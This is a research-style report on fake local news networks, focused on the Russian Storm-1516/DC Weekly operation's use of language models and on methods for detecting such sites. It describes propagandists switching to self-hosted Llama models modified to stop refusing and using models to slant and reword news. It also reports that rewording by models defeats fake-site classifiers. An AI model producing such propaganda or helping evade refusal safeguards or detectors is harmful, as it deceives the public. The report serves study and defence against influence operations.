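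Small advertising operators who would otherwise have paid for writing gained the most from language models. One hundred stories a month at $4 each would cost $400, and the address and hosting about $6 more, so *s* is nearly 0.99. At one cent a story, the monthly bill falls from $406 to $7. At $5 per 1,000 views, a site needs about 1,400 views a month to cover the smaller bill. With paid writing it would have needed about 81,000, so hardly anyone would have run one that way.

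Template networks saved much less on the stories they already published, since a templated story about fuel prices cost them about half a cent. They could save only what they paid people to write. Royal and Napoli counted about 4,200 human-written stories on Metric Media's and related sites in 78 days, or roughly 20,000 a year. At $50 each, a generous estimate, those would cost $1 million a year. That is about a seventh of the roughly $7 million a year clients were paying the network, or a little over a fifth if money from the network's own foundation is excluded. At Journatic's rate of $4 a story, the share would be around 1%. The true share was probably lower than these estimates, because the 78 days covered a disputed election, when the network was publishing more than usual.

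For partisan operators who advertise heavily, *s* is probably even smaller. The Main Street Sentinel spent $1.2 million on Facebook and Instagram advertising in 2022, and the cost of writing for a single site would be very small by comparison.

State propaganda agencies fall in between. In 2014 the Internet Research Agency had a budget of about $10 million, and Musser cites a report that half of it was to be paid in cash, probably as wages for its 600 employees. Even if all 600 had been writers, *s* would have been 0.5, so cheap text could have saved the agency at most half its budget. Musser adds that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. He also notes that an agency may not want the saving, for instance if its managers gain status from the size of their staff. It could instead keep the same people and have them publish far more.

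## A Russian-backed site before and after it adopted a language model

DC Weekly, a Russian-backed site that posed as a Washington news outlet, published about 2.4 times as many articles a day after it began using a language model in September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyzed its articles from before and after the switch, and is the closest thing to a direct test of how AI changes a fake news site. Lower writing costs can't explain the rise in output, because the site had previously copied its routine articles from other outlets without paying anyone to write them.

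### How the researchers dated the switch

The site had existed in that form since June 2021. It used a ready-made publishing template and fictional journalists, and it belonged to an operation that planted false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. The researchers identified the operation and downloaded almost every post before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. The site published 22,889 articles during the study period, April to November 2023, so the operator was not reacting to public exposure in that time.

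The researchers traced every story published before September 20 to a small group of other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The operator had copied the stories word for word, sometimes replacing the source's name with DC Weekly's. For stories published from September 20 on, searches for snippets of the text found no matches, although many still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as an article published elsewhere that day. One article from September 20 included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views might not be those of Fox News.

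The date is convincing because the wording changed when the first slip of this kind appeared. Later slips revealed some of the operator's instructions. According to one note, the article was cynical about NATO and American politicians, and according to another, it favored Republicans and Trump. The operator also had the model score source articles for importance (a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the tax authority got 75), so the model probably helped choose stories as well as rewrite them.

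### Output and range of topics

DC Weekly's output fell sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before that and found the 2.4-fold increase. That ratio and their article total imply that the site published roughly 65 to 80 articles a day in the busier months and 160 to 190 after the switch, depending on how far output fell in between. The average template site published seven a day, so in the busier months DC Weekly was already publishing about ten times as much by copying and pasting.

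The researchers also fitted trends to the weekly counts before and after the switch and found a statistically significant jump between them. This adds little, because the counts were low in the weeks just before the switch, so any recovery would look like a jump.

To measure the range of topics, they used a statistical model that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and estimates what share of an article belongs to each one. They settled on 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, where *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i*:

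*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

An article entirely about one topic scores 0. With natural logarithms, an article split 92% to 8% between two topics scores about 0.28, and one split 84% to 16% scores about 0.44. The average score rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. The average also rose with every other number of topics the researchers tried, from 4 to 48.

The score measures how mixed the topics are within each article, so the higher average is weaker evidence of a broader site than it appears. A site with one article about football, one about taxes and one about Ukraine could score 0. The average might have risen only because the model added background to each story.

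In a second test, the researchers used another language model to score, from 0 to 1, how well each article supported a sentence about a particular subject, such as "The text mentions guns."

| Subject | Average score, June 2023 | Average score, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7 would have raised the scores for guns and international news at almost any outlet. But the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The most likely cause is that the site had begun taking most of its stories from Fox News and Russian state media.

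The model made that change practical. Before, the operator needed English articles that already had the right slant, and only a few sites published them. A language model could add the slant to a Fox News report or translate a Russian one. If a shortage of suitable articles had limited the site's output, this would explain why output rose even though copying was already almost free.

### The survey experiment

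The researchers also tested whether readers found the rewritten articles less convincing. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and agreed on the main claim of each. They used the survey platform Prolific to recruit 892 American adults, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation. They excluded eight who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check, which left 880. Each participant read material from one period, then rated how much they agreed with the main claim and how credible they found the site, both from 1 to 5.

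Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their claims. The copied ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale (p = 0.513), or about a twentieth of a point on the original scale. That difference and p-value imply a 95% range of about −0.02 to 0.05, so a large change in credibility is unlikely, at least for these articles. Participants were no less willing to share the AI versions.

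The comparison used only ten articles from each period, so a different selection could have given a different result. It was also narrower than a general comparison of human and AI writing, because writers at partisan outlets wrote the earlier articles and the later ones were AI rewrites of other people's reporting. It shows that an early commercial model could rewrite news without making it noticeably less persuasive than the propaganda the site had been copying.

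### What else may have changed

Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. They studied one site without a comparison group, so they couldn't check whether similar sites that didn't adopt AI also grew that autumn. The slowdown before the switch suggests a reorganization. It was part of adopting AI if the operator was busy building the new system, but if he had lost staff or was waiting for money, the site might have recovered anyway.

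Some evidence about the funding comes from data that hackers published in November 2026, taken from the devices of John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff whom researchers regard as the operator. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that Yuri Khoroshevsky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake sites in 2022 and 2023. Earlier press reports identified Khoroshevsky as a member of a sabotage unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. So the sites had funding well before the switch to a language model, though the funding may have increased that autumn.

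The leak seems to be genuine. Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that the German newsroom Correctiv checked samples against other data, and that one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that was in the leak.

Lyndell (2026), who read Dougan's messages for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, concludes in *Johnny on the spot* that Dougan received virtually no money for his propaganda work. Lyndell reports that in July 2022 Dougan needed to show a bank balance of just under $2,000 to get a Russian residence permit, and a friend had to send him some of it.

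His sponsors could probably have paid people to do the same rewriting. At Journatic's rate of $4 a story, 160 to 190 articles a day would cost about a quarter of a million dollars a year, a fortieth of the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget. Before September 2023 the operator evidently didn't think original wording was worth that much. Interviews in Taiwan and India also suggest that efficiency is the main benefit of AI for propagandists (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025, in a different study also titled *Generative Propaganda*).

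### From one site to hundreds

In the months after the BBC exposed the operation, similar sites appeared for other American cities. Recorded Future (2024), a cybersecurity company, reported that some imitated defunct newspapers in Miami, Chicago and New York. Dougan said that he owned the new web addresses and denied that they were part of a Russian operation.

Researchers call the wider campaign Storm-1516. Recorded Future calls it CopyCop, a name others use only for its websites. Dougan is connected to the campaign through the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank led by Valery Korovin. Bernhard traces Dougan's work for the center to 2021, when it wanted him to handle the website and video streams for a planned foundation. The leaked data also include a simulation of a program Dougan wrote to distribute AI-written articles in bulk, which Bernhard describes as the heart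 of the campaign.

| Date | Sites | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 10–12, 2024 | 120 | New registrations in three days | Recorded Future |
| 2024 | 167 | Sites linked to Dougan | NewsGuard |
| January to September 2025 | More than 300 | New sites | Recorded Future |
| March 2026 | 358 | AI content farms linked to Storm-1516 | NewsGuard |

The first figure comes from Recorded Future's June 2024 research summary. NewsGuard's *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* describes all 167 sites as a network posing as local American publishers, but NewsGuard added only 64 of them to its list of fake local outlets. NewsGuard's figure of 358 appears to be the latest published total.

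These figures don't form a single series. The 167 sites and the 300 later ones total far more than 358, so many had presumably closed by March 2026 or were never on NewsGuard's list. Closures are common. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) studied 84 of the campaign's French sites, all of which have since shut down.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) gives the best breakdown of the 2025 expansion, listing 94 sites aimed at Germany's federal election, at least 141 posing as French media, and 35 American ones, all registered on January 29. Others published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. Metric Media had shown in 2020 that setting up hundreds of sites was possible without AI, but a language model lets someone in Moscow fill a site in Swahili without employing anyone who speaks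 it. Some of the new sites were carelessly made and still had their template's sample masthead, "The World Times."

### The move to self-hosted models

The network first used OpenAI's technology and later moved to models running on its own servers. Belton (2024) reported in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* that a GRU officer had funded Dougan, and that some of the payments came after his sites began having access problems. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025), the GRU allegedly paid him to set up and manage an AI server in Russia.

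Recorded Future thinks the server ran one of two versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Other developers had modified both versions so that they would no longer refuse requests. The evidence is circumstantial. Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama model at a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, where he complained about the Western bias of existing models. He later showed French television a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. One of his sites also published model-generated text that gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, which is close to the cutoff of a Llama 3 model.

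Icard and colleagues tested this attribution on 2,646 of the French articles. Language models asked to rewrite a text tend to change it less if a machine wrote it, so the researchers had seven models rewrite the propaganda and a set of articles from the real French press. All three suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less. But so did two Mistral models, which nobody had suspected, and one of them showed the largest difference. The test is therefore better evidence that a machine wrote the articles than of which model it was.

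The change of model did not fix the network's mistakes and may have made the network sloppier. Icard and colleagues found traces of instructions or similar slips in 238 articles, 9% of the total, across 50 of the 84 sites. The count is approximate because they searched with a language model and did not check its accuracy against human judgments. One article about Jeffrey Epstein ended with a ten-point checklist of how well the model had followed its instructions. According to the checklist, the model had rewritten the source in French, removed references to other media, condemned Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky, and written positively about Vladimir Putin. An instruction about France's economic problems was marked as not applicable, with a note that some economic criticism had been added anyway.

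Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals also makes it worse at following instructions. If so, an operator who loses access to commercial models has to use one that follows instructions less well, but this matters little to an operator who doesn't mind publishing such notes. The outcome fits Musser's low estimate of what monitoring by AI companies can achieve.

### Filler and invented stories

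These sites publish most of their articles to look like working news outlets. The campaign's most important propaganda is a small number of invented stories. DC Weekly carried just over a dozen of these, fewer than one per thousand articles. Wack and colleagues are mostly counting slanted versions of real news when they write that AI helped the site produce more disinformation. Their study doesn't show that the number of invented stories rose.

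The 35 American sites registered in January 2025 looked like local news portals but mainly covered national and international news, especially the war in Ukraine, with sections on entertainment and technology. By September, only six had published one of the campaign's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 went on publishing rewritten news. Recorded Future believes the operators keep such sites in reserve until they need somewhere to publish a fabricated story.

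The Russian network attributed its filler articles to more convincing authors than Metric Media did. Recorded Future (2024) counted more than 1,000 fake journalist personas in June 2024. The sites were posting altered versions of other outlets' articles within 24 hours of the originals.

The invented stories take more work. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise probably prepares most of them, and Dougan some, often with forged documents or videos of supposed whistleblowers. In March 2025 one site used an almost certainly forged document on Ukrainian presidential letterhead to suggest that Zelensky was paying American journalists to attack Trump. The following month, Capital City Daily posted a video in which a supposed member of a Mexican cartel said that Ukraine was selling American weapons to the cartels. The French site Courrier France 24 added its own logo and broadcast graphics to videos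 to make them look like television reports.

In 2024 Recorded Future judged that people had probably written these targeted stories. The distinction between human-written and AI-written stories has since become less clear. In June 2025 Silver City News ran an "exclusive" about supposed Russian plans for a huge attack on Ukraine. The text ended with a language model's note that its rewrite was meant to be clear and concise. A person may still have invented the story and used AI only to word it.

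### How the stories spread

In early June 2024, Recorded Future found that the routine AI articles on the new sites had received little or no attention on social media. The invented stories spread much further because the campaign's network of influencers promotes them. DC Weekly's best-known invented story, that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media accounts, and members of Congress repeated it.

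A fake newspaper gives influencers something to link to that looks respectable. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organization closely tied to the campaign, publishes similar fabrications on its own website. Social media platforms sometimes limit the visibility of links to that website, so the foundation's contributors republish the stories elsewhere. In one case, two influencers linked to foundation material republished on a site called the London Times, posting within 20 minutes of each other with identical wording. Other Russian networks then pick up some of the stories, as InfoDefense and Portal Kombat did with the Silver City News "exclusive."

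The sites don't need regular readers for stories to spread this way, and most had no social media accounts. One exception, a site posing as a grassroots movement for Alberta's independence from Canada, had accounts on TikTok and YouTube. Recorded Future describes engagement with the campaign's stories as high and largely organic, meaning that ordinary users shared them too. But shares don't show how many people believed a story, and some people may have shared it to mock it.

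The campaign was still active in 2026, although the EU had sanctioned Dougan in December 2025. Hock reports that it tried to inflame opinion before two German state elections. Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, found that Kremlin-backed groups were returning to earlier tactics before the US midterms. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) attributes fabricated claims about three Democrats to the campaign, but the outlet is little known and its report needs confirmation. Lyndell describes Dougan as by then broke, at odds with his handlers and furious about Russia's internet censorship, which he feared would cut him off completely.

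## Whether the sites have become harder to detect

Articles on fake local news sites are much harder to recognize now than when operators produced them from templates. Connections between the sites are about as easy to find as before, because many operators still set up their sites in bulk and leave traces in public records.

Detecting a fake local news site can mean recognizing that a machine wrote its text, identifying an article as coming from such a site, or linking several sites to one operator. A method that works for one task may be useless for another. Metric Media's fuel price reports used sentences that a person had written, so an AI detector is unlikely to flag them. The same detector may flag a small-town paper that has a newsroom but uses AI to generate its weather reports. An investigator can show that dozens of sites have the same operator without reading their articles.

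### Why template articles were easy to spot

A template puts nearly the same sentences on hundreds of sites, so anyone who searches for one of those sentences can find the other sites. In *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) measured this repetition by drawing 40,000 articles at random from Horne and Gruppi's collection and removing near-duplicates with a program. This cut the sample by 76%, while the same step removed less than 10% of articles from real local outlets. The sample included only about one in 200 articles in the collection, so it missed most copies of any given story. A larger sample would probably have shrunk even more.

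The remaining articles still looked unusual. They averaged about nine sentences, compared with 23 in real local news, and a larger share of their sentences were simple. Their vocabulary was also narrower, but part of that difference reflects their length, because the measure used (distinct words divided by the square root of all words) tends to be lower for short texts.

Shahriar and colleagues then trained several classifiers to tell these articles from real local news. Many articles still followed a template after the near-duplicates were removed, so the researchers grouped similar articles and kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a classifier could have scored well by memorizing templates.

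The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged articles that come from fake local sites, and recall is the share of fake-site articles that the classifier flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, so a classifier with 90% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of about 85%. A low value for either pulls the score down, so a classifier can't do well by flagging almost nothing. The best classifier, with an F1 of 89%, was a version of BERT, an early Google language model that researchers often retrain to sort texts. Classifiers that used only features such as sentence counts and vocabulary reached 80% at most, so the actual words and subjects also helped.

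Software for detecting false news was little help. When the researchers ran three fake-news classifiers on the template articles, 60% of the articles were not flagged as fake by any of them, and only 7% were flagged by all three. A report on school enrolment, for example, can be accurate and still come from a site that hides who runs it.

### Rewording the articles

Shahriar and colleagues tested how well the BERT classifier handled text rewritten by language models by having eight models reword the fake-site articles in the test set. They left the real local articles unchanged.

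| Version of the fake-site articles | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 89% |
| Reworded by Gemma 2B, the easiest to detect | 69% |
| Reworded by Qwen 7B, the hardest to detect among the downloadable models | 61% |
| Reworded by Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50% |
| Reworded by GPT-4o mini | 48% |

A classifier that flagged every article would have an F1 of 67% on equal numbers of fake and real articles, and rewording by seven of the eight models lowered the score below even that. If the classifier wrongly flagged about a tenth of the real articles, which would fit its original accuracy, an F1 of 48% means it caught only about one in three of the reworded articles. Before the rewording, it had caught nearly nine in ten.

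Retraining recovered much of the loss. The researchers continued training BERT on a mixture of real local news and reworded articles, and its F1 on reworded articles rose from 49% to 74% or 75%. Training on half of the new examples produced most of the gain. The retrained classifier became only slightly worse at recognizing the original template articles, and mixing some of those into the new training data limited the decline to about 1%.

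The recovery probably would not hold up on real websites. The real articles date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so hardly any of them can have been written by a chatbot. The retrained classifier may therefore have learned to treat signs of machine writing as signs of a fake site. If so, it would also flag many honest articles in the newspapers that Russell and colleagues studied, where 9% of articles contained AI text.

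The test may also understate the problem, because the models were small and are now old, and the articles were simulations made by rewording template stories. Prism and the South Florida Standard started from stories by real reporters, with quotations and details that a template could not supply. Such articles resemble real local news much more closely than a reworded template report on fuel prices does.

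### Telling that a machine wrote the text

The prospects for detecting AI text looked poor in 2024. For *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2024) took the first version of Meta's Llama, trained mostly on English, and trained it further on 40,000 Italian news articles. They estimated that repeating one of their training runs and generating the articles would cost as little as $100 in rented computing power.

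The researchers then showed native Italian speakers a passage followed by a continuation, and asked whether a machine had written the continuation. Five people rated each continuation. For the largest model, their averaged ratings were correct 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the extra training, the same model's text was easier to detect (74%), partly because it sometimes switched to English mid-article.

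Software did better, but only under conditions that are rare outside a laboratory. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model assigns the altered versions a lower probability. Such changes tend to lower the probability of the model's own writing more than that of human writing. DetectGPT was right about 80% of the time, but it requires probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and an investigator usually doesn't know which model that was.

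DetectGPT worked badly when it scored articles with a different model from the one that wrote them. It was tested on pairs of articles, one written by a human and one by an Italian version of the language model Mistral. When that same model did the scoring, DetectGPT gave the machine-written article the more suspicious score in 94% of pairs. When Italian versions of two Llama models did the scoring, it did so in only 55% and 61% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

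Puccetti and colleagues also trained classifiers on 8,000 articles, half of them machine-written, and the classifiers were right 84% to 92% of the time. When trained on 2,000 articles, most did little better than chance.

Few local sites would supply that many examples. Howard counted two to six stories a day on Prism's Grand Traverse site. At that rate, one site would take about two to five and a half years to publish 4,000 machine-written articles, while Prism's 84 county titles together could have published them in less than four weeks. But an investigator would first have to know that the 84 titles belonged to the same network.

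There is now a practical way to detect such sites, although Puccetti and colleagues had concluded that there was none. Newer detectors such as Binoculars and Pangram can judge a text without knowing which model wrote it, and NewsGuard already uses Pangram to find sites for its AI list. In September 2026, He and Govindan tested Pangram on 660 posts that Wix's updated website builder had generated and 660 pages archived in 2014, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. Binoculars, which is free, would have misclassified at least 37.5% of them at any threshold.

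Pangram's result is impressive, though all the machine-written posts came from one website builder. It made no mistakes on 660 human pages, but its true false positive rate could still be up to about 0.5%. Binoculars had worked well on Wix sites generated in 2025, so a detector that works today may fail on the next generation of models unless someone keeps updating it.

Detectors also do worse on short articles. In one set of tests cited by He and Govindan, Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written texts of 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, and 20% of those half as long. Their own program skips any page shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words. The average article in the template networks had 134 words, and Good Daily's newsletters consisted of short summaries. If an operator used a language model to write items of that length, the program would discard most of them without testing them.

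### Why a good detector still accuses the wrong sites

In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, a detector with a 1% false positive rate found every machine-written site, but about one in six of the sites it flagged was human-written. Real detectors miss some machine-written sites, and lowering their false positive rate makes them miss more. On one standard set of test texts, reducing Binoculars' false positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of machine-written texts it missed from 20% to 27%.

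The table applies those rates to the same 10,000 sites, 500 of them machine-written. The last row is the earlier example.

| False positive rate | Share missed | Machine-written sites flagged | Human-written sites flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 400 | 475 | 54% |
| 1% | 27% | 365 | 95 | 21% |
| 1% | 0% | 500 | 95 | 16% |

Results are worse for the harder task of recognizing articles from fake local sites. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 local articles come from such sites, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Those rates are close to what BERT achieved on the original template articles. The classifier would flag 45 fake-site articles and 95 real ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

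Judging a site by many of its articles helps a great deal because random mistakes tend to cancel out, and He and Govindan reduced their false positive rate to 0.12% this way. But it doesn't help when a detector makes the same mistake on every page. One of the human-written sites their program misclassified hosts the text of the Bible. That text appears so often in training data that it is highly predictable to language models, and Binoculars treats predictability as a sign of machine writing. A local paper that mostly prints official notices in standard wording might be misclassified for the same reason, however many of its pages the program checked.

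If a detector's results fed directly into a blocking list, a small newspaper wrongly flagged as fake could lose its advertising. So a person still has to check whether a flagged site has a newsroom, and automated detection mainly reduces the number of sites to check.

### Tying sites to one operator

Every website needs a registered address and a server, and most also carry code from companies that count visitors, monitor performance or sell advertising. These leave infrastructure evidence that can link sites regardless of what their articles say.

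Bengani's first investigation, which Columbia Journalism Review published in 2019, shows how the method works. She began with one of the Michigan sites that the Lansing State Journal had exposed. Many of its stories came from Michigan Business Daily, and she found that every state had a similar site. She looked up Rhode Island's in a database of tracking codes and found that it shared an identifier from New Relic, a company that monitors website performance, with 138 sites. One was BlockShopper, Timpone's property news site, and registration records showed that he had also registered some of the others.

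Bengani then looked up the 138 sites' IP addresses (the numbers that identify the servers they run on) and searched for other sites at the same addresses. She checked the new sites for tracking codes, which led to more sites, and repeated the process. She ended up with at least 450 sites on about 25 IP addresses, an average of roughly 18 per address.

The method can also produce false matches. Bengani looked up one website hosted by Squarespace and one hosted by Wix, and found more than five million web addresses at each site's IP address. Sharing a server with that many sites is not evidence of a connection, so she checked matches by hand. Registration records were also becoming less useful as more owners hid their names, partly because of new European regulation.

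Some of the evidence was much simpler. By August 2020, the Facebook pages of the network's business sites listed either Metric Media or Franklin Archer as their owner. The two companies gave different addresses but the same telephone number, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

These reports do not seem to have made the operators more careful. Horne and Gruppi looked up the same networks on January 9, 2024, four years after Bengani's first report, and found 1,072 surviving outlets on 16 IP addresses, an average of 67 per address and nearly four times the 2019 average. Metric Media's outlets used five addresses. The figures for the separate networks add up to 20 addresses, four more than the total, so some of the supposedly separate networks were still sharing servers.

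The best recent example comes from the 2026 midterms, when ChatGPT was citing sites that promoted mostly Democratic candidates. These sites belonged to a group of 37 that the digital security firm VisionHeight had identified. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), a summary of Huo's investigation for NPR, reports that all 37 were set up on September 15 and all but one were registered within eight minutes. The evidence came from registration records and digital certificates, which let browsers connect to a site securely. Andreas Sjöstedt, a co-founder of another forensics firm, Erebus, gathered data on this independently of VisionHeight.

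The registration times are convincing evidence because the sites also had similar designs and served the same purpose. They would be weak evidence alone, because people around the world register hundreds of unrelated web addresses in any eight minutes. NPR published its findings on October 30, less than seven weeks after the sites were set up.

Even the suspicion that the operator had used AI came partly from timing. VisionHeight pointed to the number of articles that appeared in batches during September and October. This suggests automation but doesn't prove it, because writers could have prepared the articles in advance.

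The operator is still unknown. NPR could not reach anyone behind the sites. A candidate the sites promoted and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee denied involvement, and several other political groups did not reply. Infrastructure evidence makes it much easier to show that sites share an operator than to identify that operator. Bengani was able to identify Timpone because he had put his own name on some of the registrations.

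Shared advertising accounts can be more revealing, because the operator needs to get paid. Websites with the same Google AdSense identifier send their advertising income to the same recipient. Among sites with an identifier, He and Govindan found that 17.3% of the machine-written ones shared theirs with another site in the study, compared with 8.8% of the others. The true shares are probably higher, since most of the sites came from a random sample of the web, which would often miss an operator's other sites.

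Matching sites by the software they run is less reliable, because many unrelated people build websites with the same popular tools. The researchers found 270 groups of machine-written sites that ran identical combinations of software, but 93 of those groups also matched sites that were not mostly machine-written.

### Whether investigators ever depended on the text

Most investigations started when somebody noticed an unfamiliar publication. In *Investigating local partisan shadow news* (2020), a Columbia Journalism Review interview, Bengani said that her first report was possible only because of the work of the Lansing State Journal, whose reporter had noticed unfamiliar sites appearing in Michigan. Bengani then visited one of them and read on its "About" page that the company planned to launch a thousand sites, when only about thirty were known. In another case, printed copies of a Catholic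 newspaper from the same network arrived on people's doorsteps, and one recipient alerted the editor of a religious news site.

Operators' careless mistakes later helped people discover or trace Prism, Good Daily and the South Florida Standard. None of these discoveries required an AI detector, and better prose would not have prevented them.

The text did help in some investigations. Etling's reporters recognized their own stories on the revived Ashland Daily Tidings, and chatbot error messages gave away many of the first sites on NewsGuard's AI list. For DC Weekly, searches for snippets of text found the sources of the copied articles but not of the reworded ones. Rewording makes copying harder for investigators to trace, because anyone can check a copied sentence for free with a search engine, while finding a reworded story takes someone who knows the original or software that compares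 facts and quotations.

### What a careful operator could hide

Most of the infrastructure evidence exists because operators didn't try very hard to hide it. A more careful operator could use separate servers, accounts and registration details for each site. This doesn't require a language model, and most of it was already possible in 2019, when Bengani described private registration and mass hosting as limits on her method.

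Keeping the sites separate takes more work as their number grows, though. A network saves money by running a thousand sites from one system, and it would lose much of that saving if each site had its own accounts. AI agents could do some of this routine work, which would make a large, well-hidden network cheaper, but no known operator appears to have used them this way.

Operators also differ in how much they lose if someone connects their sites. Metric Media kept publishing for years after Bengani exposed it, and its clients kept paying, so it had little reason to hide its servers. An advertising business has more to lose, because Google could cut off the income from every site by closing one shared account. Splitting the accounts would reduce that risk, but each account would still need a payee.

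Money and promotion are probably the hardest things to conceal. The Morning Mirror, which posed as a local news aggregator in 2024, named an obscure company, Star Spangled Media, as its owner. CJR (2024) used information exposed by an advertising portal to find evidence of ties to a liberal group that doesn't disclose its donors. Using a language model to write the articles would not have hidden that information.

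A single site is harder to investigate than a network because infrastructure evidence is mainly useful for finding what several sites have in common. Before language models, an operator with only one site had to pay writers, copy articles that anyone could trace, or publish templated pages that looked thin without a network of similar sites. Now one person can fill a site with original-looking local stories for a few dollars a month. Language models are most likely to have made operators harder to find when they run only one site, but evidence for this is also the scarcest, because a successful single site would not appear in any of the investigations. The closest known case is the Ashland Daily Tidings, whose operator nobody has publicly identified.

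## Who visits the sites and whether readers trust them

Fake local news sites had few readers before language models, and nobody has shown that they have many more now. About 3.7% of American adults visited one around the 2020 presidential election, and the heaviest reader in that study opened ten articles. By 2024 more people were visiting AI-generated sites of all kinds, but those visits were still a small share of Americans' exposure to untrustworthy websites.

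Visits are weak evidence that readers trust a site, since people may open a page and leave at once. Trust is also weak evidence of persuasion, because people may trust a site that never changes their minds.

### Visits around the 2020 election

The 3.7% comes from *The Consumption of Pink Slime Journalism* (2023), by Ryan Moore, Ross Dahlke, Priyanjana Bengani and Jeffrey Hancock. They analyzed the web browsing of a panel of American adults in the months around the election and counted how many visited at least one pink slime site. In the same records, 36.4% of people visited a local news site and 39.1% visited a known misinformation site, according to Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023). About ten times as many people visited a local news site as visited a pink slime site.

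The 3.7% represents more than 9 million Americans, but it is probably based on a few dozen people who visited the sites. Moore and Dahlke (2023) and *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs* (Dahlke and Hancock, 2025), two related studies of browsing around the same election, used samples of 1,151 and 1,194 adults. If the pink slime panel was about as large, roughly 43 people in it visited a site, and the true share could be anywhere from about 2.6% to 4.8%. That range is narrow enough to show that the audience was small, but so few visitors would provide only weak evidence about who the readers were.

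Earlier research had found that Trump supporters and older, conservative white adults were most likely to visit misinformation sites. Visitors to pink slime sites were more often under 30 and more often supported Biden. This may be partly because the study included Courier Newsroom, the progressive network. *Trends of Pink Slime Journalism Advertisement Expenditure and Spread on Facebook* (Lepird, Ng and Carley, 2025) reports that Courier spent about $910,000 on Facebook advertising in 2020, over four times as much as Metric Media, and that more than 60% of the audience for Courier's advertisements was under 45. The young Biden supporters in the panel may have been following those advertisements and never have seen a templated article.

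Hardly anyone could have been reading the template stories that gave the networks their enormous output. Moore told Local News Initiative that nobody in the panel data opened the stories about subjects such as fuel prices and professional licences, although these made up well over half of what the sites published. A language model that produced more filler of the same kind would presumably have attracted no more readers.

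The fake local news articles people opened came from sites that were, on average, about 500 miles from the reader's home. Real local news was no closer, at about 600 miles.

The study also found no link between living in a news desert (an area without a local newspaper) and visiting a pink slime site. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues reached the same conclusion with far more data in *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts*. They used anonymized browsing records for August and September 2021 from millions of Americans who used Microsoft Edge and had agreed to share their data. Pink slime sites received almost no traffic. In the simplest comparison, counties without a newspaper had 0.09 fewer pink slime views per million web requests than other counties, with a 95% range from about 0.5 fewer to 0.3 more (about one extra view per three million requests).

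Edge users on desktop computers tend to be older than average, and there was no national election that year, so some traffic is probably missing. But the result doesn't fit well with the idea that people who lose their newspaper look for a substitute and find a fake one. Greene and colleagues found some evidence that these people read more national news instead.

Dahlke concluded that the sites "weren't very successful", whatever their purpose. Penny Abernathy, who studies the decline of local newspapers at Northwestern University, thinks visits are the wrong measure because the operators want to publish something so divisive that social media picks it up. This happened in May 2022, when West Cook News, a Metric Media site in Illinois, falsely reported that a high school was going to grade students by race. The school denied it, but national conservative outlets repeated the story, and reading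 it there would not count as a visit to West Cook News in the browsing data.

Nikki Usher, who studies news at the University of San Diego, replied that such successes are as rare as any other viral local story. Both can be right, because the sites usually had tiny audiences but occasionally published a story that spread widely.

### Sharing on Facebook and Twitter

Facebook supplied 17.7% of the visits to pink slime sites in the 2020 study, more than any other social media platform. Lepird and colleagues collected about 1.1 million posts on public Facebook pages and 43,357 in public groups that linked to the sites between 2019 and August 2024. Most of the page posts came from the sites' official pages, so they reflect marketing. The group posts are better evidence of reader interest, but they made up less than 4% of the total. They appeared in 8,528 groups, an average of about five posts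 per group over more than five years.

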